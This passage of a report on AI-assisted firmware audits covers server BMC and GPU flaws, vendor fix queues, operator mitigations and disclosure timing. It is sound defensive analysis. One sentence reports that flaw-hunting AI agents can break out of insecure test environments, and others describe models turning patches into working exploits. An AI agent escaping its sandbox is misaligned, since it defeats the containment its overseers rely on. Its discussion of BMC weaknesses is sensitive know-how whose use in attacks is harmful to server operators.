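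Duplicate reports could become a bigger problem for firmware vendors as more customers audit the same products. Moore compared eight models on HPE's firmware. If eight customers had each used a different one of those models and reported everything it found, HPE would have received 72 reports about 12 possible problems. A model can group similar reports, but someone still has to check that they describe the same flaw. Otherwise, the vendor may close a report of a different flaw as a duplicate and leave that flaw unfixed.

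Customers could prevent some of this by sharing an audit, as S.A.F.E. allows, or by dividing a vendor's products among themselves, though fewer models would then examine each product. Sharing unfixed flaws also gives more people the chance to leak them.

A vendor can shorten the queue most by removing a whole class of flaw. Google used CodeMender to annotate parts of libwebp, an image library, with the size of each block of memory. The compiler uses these annotations to add checks that stop the program from reading or writing past the end of a block. Attackers had used a libwebp flaw that allowed this, CVE-2023-4863, to break into iPhones without the user doing anything. According to Popa and Flynn, the checks would have made that flaw and most others like it in the annotated code impossible to exploit.

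The same approach could work for firmware written in C, but it wouldn't remove the built-in passwords and faulty logins that Moore found in BMCs. A vendor could also replace all the firmware code that builds commands from users' text, which would address commands hidden in a form or setting, as in CoreWeave's flaw. These changes affect much more code than a single fix, so they need more testing. They are easier to justify in a new product than in a server already running.

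### What NVIDIA's published flaws show

Hardware vendors don't publish the length of their queues. The closest public evidence is the number of flaws they announce, usually along with a fix. The tracking site stack.watch gives these totals for NVIDIA:

| Year | Published flaws | Average severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 6.22 |
| 2024 | 34 | 6.81 |
| 2025 | 174 | 6.74 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 418 | 7.33 |

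NVIDIA published about 40 flaws a month in 2026, compared with fewer than 15 in 2025. If most of them came with fixes, its capacity to fix flaws has grown a lot. Models like Mythos Preview can't have caused the whole rise, because the number had already grown fivefold in 2025, before Anthropic announced that model.

Much of the growth is also outside firmware. The 50 most recent entries on stack.watch are all in other software, including 13 in OpenShell, which isolates AI agents, and eight in Slurm, which schedules jobs on large groups of servers. These programs matter to labs, and one of the Slurm flaws could expose authentication keys. But NVIDIA can fix these programs without testing new firmware on every device.

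A bulletin from September 30 is better evidence about the lower layers. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), NVIDIA announced 114 flaws that day, about eight times as many as in May. The GPU display driver, including its kernel modules and firmware, accounted for 98 of them, of which NVIDIA rated 63 high severity and 35 medium. A hardware vendor can evidently fix about 100 flaws in one round of updates, but the bulletin doesn't show how long NVIDIA had known about them or how many others were still waiting for a fix.

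More published flaws can mean that a vendor's products are getting safer or less safe, depending on the cause:

| Reason for the increase | Effect on customers |
|---|---|
| People search harder and the vendor fixes what they find | Safer, if customers install the fixes |
| The vendor starts publishing flaws it used to fix quietly | Little change in the code, but customers know more |
| The vendor sells more products | More to update, but only for customers who use them |
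| New code contains more mistakes | Less safe |
| Attackers learn from the fixes | Less safe for customers who update slowly |

Several of these could be true of NVIDIA at once. It takes part in Project Glasswing, so its engineers may be finding more flaws themselves. NVIDIA also credits its own offensive security team with 14 of the flaws numbered in 2025. A vendor that published only the flaws that outsiders reported would have a lower count without having safer products.

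To tell these explanations apart, a lab would need to know when each flaw was introduced, when it was reported and when the fix came out. If most of the flaws are old and the time to a fix is falling, the vendor is probably clearing its backlog. If the flaws are mostly in new code, or fixes are taking longer, the higher count is a bad sign. A large customer could ask NVIDIA for these dates, along with the number of serious reports still open, before it places its next order.

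## What a lab can do before a fix exists

Until the vendor releases a fix, a lab that knows about a flaw can only use mitigations, which make the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. During that time, a private finding helps only if it leads the lab to do something it wouldn't have done anyway. Mitigations can take anywhere from minutes to years, and several depend on rights the lab may not have.

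### Six ways to respond

The smallest step is to switch off the feature that contains the flaw, if the lab has an administrator's login to the device and can manage without the feature. In AMI's login bypass, for example, the BMC accepted some requests from its own server without a password. It recognised these requests by an address written in them, and an attacker elsewhere on the network could write the same address. In the decompiled code that Eclypsium published, the BMC skips the password only if its internal connection to the server is enabled and set to allow access without one. Changing either setting alone should therefore have stopped the attack, but Eclypsium doesn't list this as a workaround, so a lab would have had to test it.

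A lab can't rely on switching off a feature if the server needs it to run, or if an attacker can switch it back on. For example, common ASPEED BMC chips come with direct routes from the server into the BMC's memory. Firmware can close these routes, but Moore warns that someone can clear the protective settings later.

If the lab needs the feature, it can restrict who connects to it. The lab must control the surrounding network to do this, but it doesn't have to change the firmware. runZero recommends accepting connections only from trusted addresses, or only through a secure VPN or a dedicated management network. A lab that knows exactly how an attack works can also put a filter in front of its BMCs that rejects the malicious requests. Network rules can't stop an attacker who has hijacked a server from reaching its BMC, because that traffic never leaves the machine. runZero's *Join Us At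 Hacker Summer Camp* describes an attack that takes this route, then moves on to the management network and other servers.

To watch for attacks, a lab needs the BMC's logs and someone who knows what to look for. Eclypsium advises looking for unexpected new accounts, like the one it created when demonstrating the AMI bypass. A lab that knows the flaw can also search old logs for signs that someone has already used it. An attacker who controls the BMC may be able to delete its logs, so the lab should keep copies on another machine. Ordinary security software is likely to miss these attacks, and an alert may come only after the attacker has copied the weights.

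A lab could try to repair the firmware itself. It would need people or models that can edit machine code, a licence that allows the change and a device that accepts firmware without the vendor's signature. If a device's signature check is weak, the patch may install, but so may an attacker's doctored firmware. Moore found one vendor whose devices read the signature-checking key from a file that a user can replace. A lab's own patches are therefore most practical for open firmware such as OpenBMC, on servers whose owner controls the signing keys.

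Moving sensitive work to other machines avoids the flaw, but the lab needs spare machines of a different type. It may not have them because, as Eclypsium points out, data centres tend to standardise on one hardware configuration, so thousands of machines can share the same flaw. A training run that fills a whole data centre is probably impossible to move, but moving encryption keys or a stored copy of the weights is much easier.

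Replacing the supplier takes longest and may not help, so for most labs it is a choice to make at the next order rather than a response to a current threat. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that when CISA listed AMI's login bypass as exploited, it gave US civilian agencies three weeks to apply mitigations, or to stop using the product if there were none. But a lab that switched to another server maker could get the same flaw again, because AMI's BMC firmware is the most widely used in the world and more than a dozen manufacturers build on it.

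### runZero's advice to operators

Moore's slides end with a prioritized list of controls for operators. The first is to turn off IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), the old standard for managing servers remotely, and use only its newer alternative, Redfish. The second is to close KCS, a channel between the server's operating system and its BMC. On many machines KCS requires no password, so anyone with full control of the server can add a BMC account or replace the BMC's firmware.

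| Control | What it prevents | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off IPMI and use only Redfish | The password weakness from 2013 and, according to Moore, most other attacks | Flaws in Redfish, such as AMI's login bypass |
| Close the server's channel to the BMC | A hijacked server taking over its BMC | Other routes inside the machine, such as those in ASPEED's chips |
| Give each BMC a unique username and password | One stolen password opening many BMCs | Login bypasses, which need no password |
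| Put each BMC on its own section of the network | One hijacked BMC attacking the others | An attack from the BMC's own server |
| Give the BMC a separate network port | The BMC showing up on the server's ordinary network | A command that lets a BMC administrator switch the port back |

A lab can take all of these steps without knowing about any new flaw, and much of the advice is old. CISA's 2013 alert, *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, told operators to keep IPMI on trusted internal networks and to use strong, unique passwords. CISA (2023) later warned that operators often overlooked BMC passwords, updates and network separation.

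Moore found 694 HPE management controllers, at 84 organisations, that still had their factory password. Of these, 269 were running the last firmware HPE released for that model, so keeping up with updates hadn't solved the problem. A lab that hasn't taken basic steps such as changing factory passwords should do so before it pays for an audit. Anthropic gives similar advice to companies waiting for patches, because basic controls help even if a patch comes late.

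A lab can use an audit to decide which machines to protect first. Suppose the lab has 10,000 servers with three kinds of BMC, and the audit finds a login bypass in only one kind, which is in 2,000 of the servers. The lab can lock down those 2,000 this week and leave the rest for planned maintenance.

An audit can also show that a control doesn't work. NVIDIA's researchers could work out even a random username on AMI's firmware, because the time it took to reject a guess revealed how many of the first letters were correct. A random username therefore didn't protect these BMCs from the 2013 weakness, which an attacker needs a valid username to exploit. In a Huawei BMC system, Moore found a built-in key with full administrator rights that still works after a password reset. The key works through SNMP, another management protocol, so a lab with this system would have to block SNMP even if its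 passwords were strong. Some other BMCs let the sender decide whether a message needs encryption, so they accept unencrypted commands even in an encrypted session.

### A login bypass and a five-month wait

Suppose a lab finds a login bypass in its BMCs that works from both the network and the server, as AMI's did, and the vendor promises a fix in five months. If the lab hadn't found the flaw, the vendor wouldn't have started on a fix until somebody else reported it. If that report had come a year later, the flaw would have remained for 17 months.

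Suppose also that each month there is a 2% chance that an attacker finds the flaw and uses it to steal the weights. Moore's general precautions reduce this to 0.4%, and switching off the vulnerable feature as well reduces it to 0.1%. If the monthly chance is p, the chance of a theft within n months is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| What the lab does | Months exposed | Monthly chance | Total chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
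| Nothing | 17 | 2% | 29% |
| Takes general precautions but does no audit | 17 | 0.4% | 7% |
| Finds and reports the flaw but takes no precautions | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| Reports it and takes general precautions | 5 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Also switches off the vulnerable feature | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

With these invented numbers, general precautions alone protect the lab better than an audit alone. Precautions also help against flaws nobody has found. Finding the flaw still helps a lab that takes precautions, because it reduces the chance of theft from 7% to 0.5%. Most of that gain comes from getting the vendor to start on a fix a year earlier.

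Reporting the flaw could also raise the monthly chance, because more people would know about it. If that chance doubled to 4%, a lab that reported the flaw and took no precautions would have an 18% chance of losing its weights within the five months.

A lab that owns its servers could reach the last row of the table in days. It would switch off the vulnerable feature, close the channel from each server to its BMC and check every BMC for unrecognised accounts. It should test the changes on a few servers first, because some of its monitoring tools may use that channel.

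A lab that rents its servers usually can't make these changes or read the BMC's logs. It has to tell the cloud provider about the flaw and ask it to act. The provider may already have closed the channel, as Moore reports that companies renting out whole servers do. If the provider has taken no precautions and waits for the vendor's fix, the chance of theft stays at 10% unless the lab moves its work.

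A lab that rents can often move off vulnerable servers more easily than one that owns them, because it can switch to another type of server or another provider if either has enough capacity. A renter can also run its model in a protected virtual machine, so that an attacker who gets from the BMC to the host usually needs another flaw to read the model's memory.

Both kinds of lab should keep the general precautions in place after the fix arrives. TechSpot reported that an attacker with limited access to some BMCs can reinstall an older version of the firmware that still has the flaw.

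### The risks of holding unfixed flaws

Details of unfixed flaws are worth stealing. In August 2025, F5, which makes networking and security products, discovered that state-backed hackers had broken into its systems. They had taken source code and details of some vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). CISA's directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), warned that the source code alone could give the hackers a technical advantage.

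F5's files covered its own products, but a lab that audits all its suppliers would hold details of flaws in many companies' products, so a single break-in could expose more people. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that in October 2026, after helping uncover serious flaws in the programming language PHP, OpenAI said it had already found several other significant vulnerabilities and was working to fix them. A lab can reduce the danger by reporting flaws quickly, storing working exploits separately from the reports and deleting exploits it no longer needs.

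The agents that search for flaws also need to be isolated, because they can break out of an insecure test environment, as OpenAI's 2026 account of the Hugging Face incident shows. For its internal audits, OpenAI creates a new isolated environment for each run and discards it afterwards, which should also leave fewer copies of exploits behind.

A lab that keeps a flaw secret also has less reason to press the vendor for a fix once it has protected its own servers, and it may even gain if its competitors stay exposed. Hospitals and banks with the same servers can't protect themselves because they don't know about the flaw. NVIDIA's audit of AMI's firmware suggests a better approach. NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers while AMI was still going through its formal process, so that NVIDIA's customers could act sooner. An AI lab has no server customers to warn, but it can send its tested mitigations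 to the vendor with the report and ask the vendor to publish them. It can also commit to a disclosure deadline before it protects its own servers, while it still has a strong reason to press for a fix.

Governments may also want a say in when a lab discloses a flaw. F5 discovered a break-in on August 9 but didn't tell the public until October 15 because the US Department of Justice had asked it to wait, according to Teiss' *F5 confirms breach linked to nation-state hackers who stole BIG-IP source code*. A government could ask a lab to keep quiet about a flaw for a similar reason, or because its own spies want to use the flaw.

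A government could also want the details for defence. After the PHP flaws, OpenAI's Brockman suggested that governments might have to fix vulnerabilities on other people's servers themselves. To do that before a public fix, they would need someone to give them details of the flaws, which would create another collection of flaws that attackers could steal. A lab should decide in advance who can approve such a request and how long any delay may last.

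### Prompt disclosure or a short embargo

The main argument for prompt disclosure is that secrecy may not last. In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If ten others reported it, some people may have found it and kept quiet. Even a rumour can be enough for someone to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw involved. He could have used it well before the public patch.

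The case for an embargo is that attackers can use an unpatched flaw as soon as it is public. The Decoder describes a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, which researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed to keep secret for five days while Linux distributions prepared patches. Other people had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Supporters of prompt disclosure can point out that the embargo failed, but the attacks also show the harm it was meant to prevent.

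Attackers don't need the best models to exploit such a gap. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, on Firefox security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

Whether to warn customers before a fix is out depends mainly on whether they have a useful mitigation. If they have none, as may be the case with GPU firmware, the embargo should normally last until a fix is available. For a BMC login bypass, a few weeks should give the vendor time to confirm the flaw and test a mitigation. The vendor should then tell all its customers which models are affected and which settings to change, but withhold the technical details until the fix is out.

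Attackers will read the notice too, so customers must be able to follow its instructions the same day. In the five-month example, the notice is still better than leaving every other customer exposed for the whole period. If anyone sees an attack during the embargo, the vendor should publish the mitigation at once, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw.
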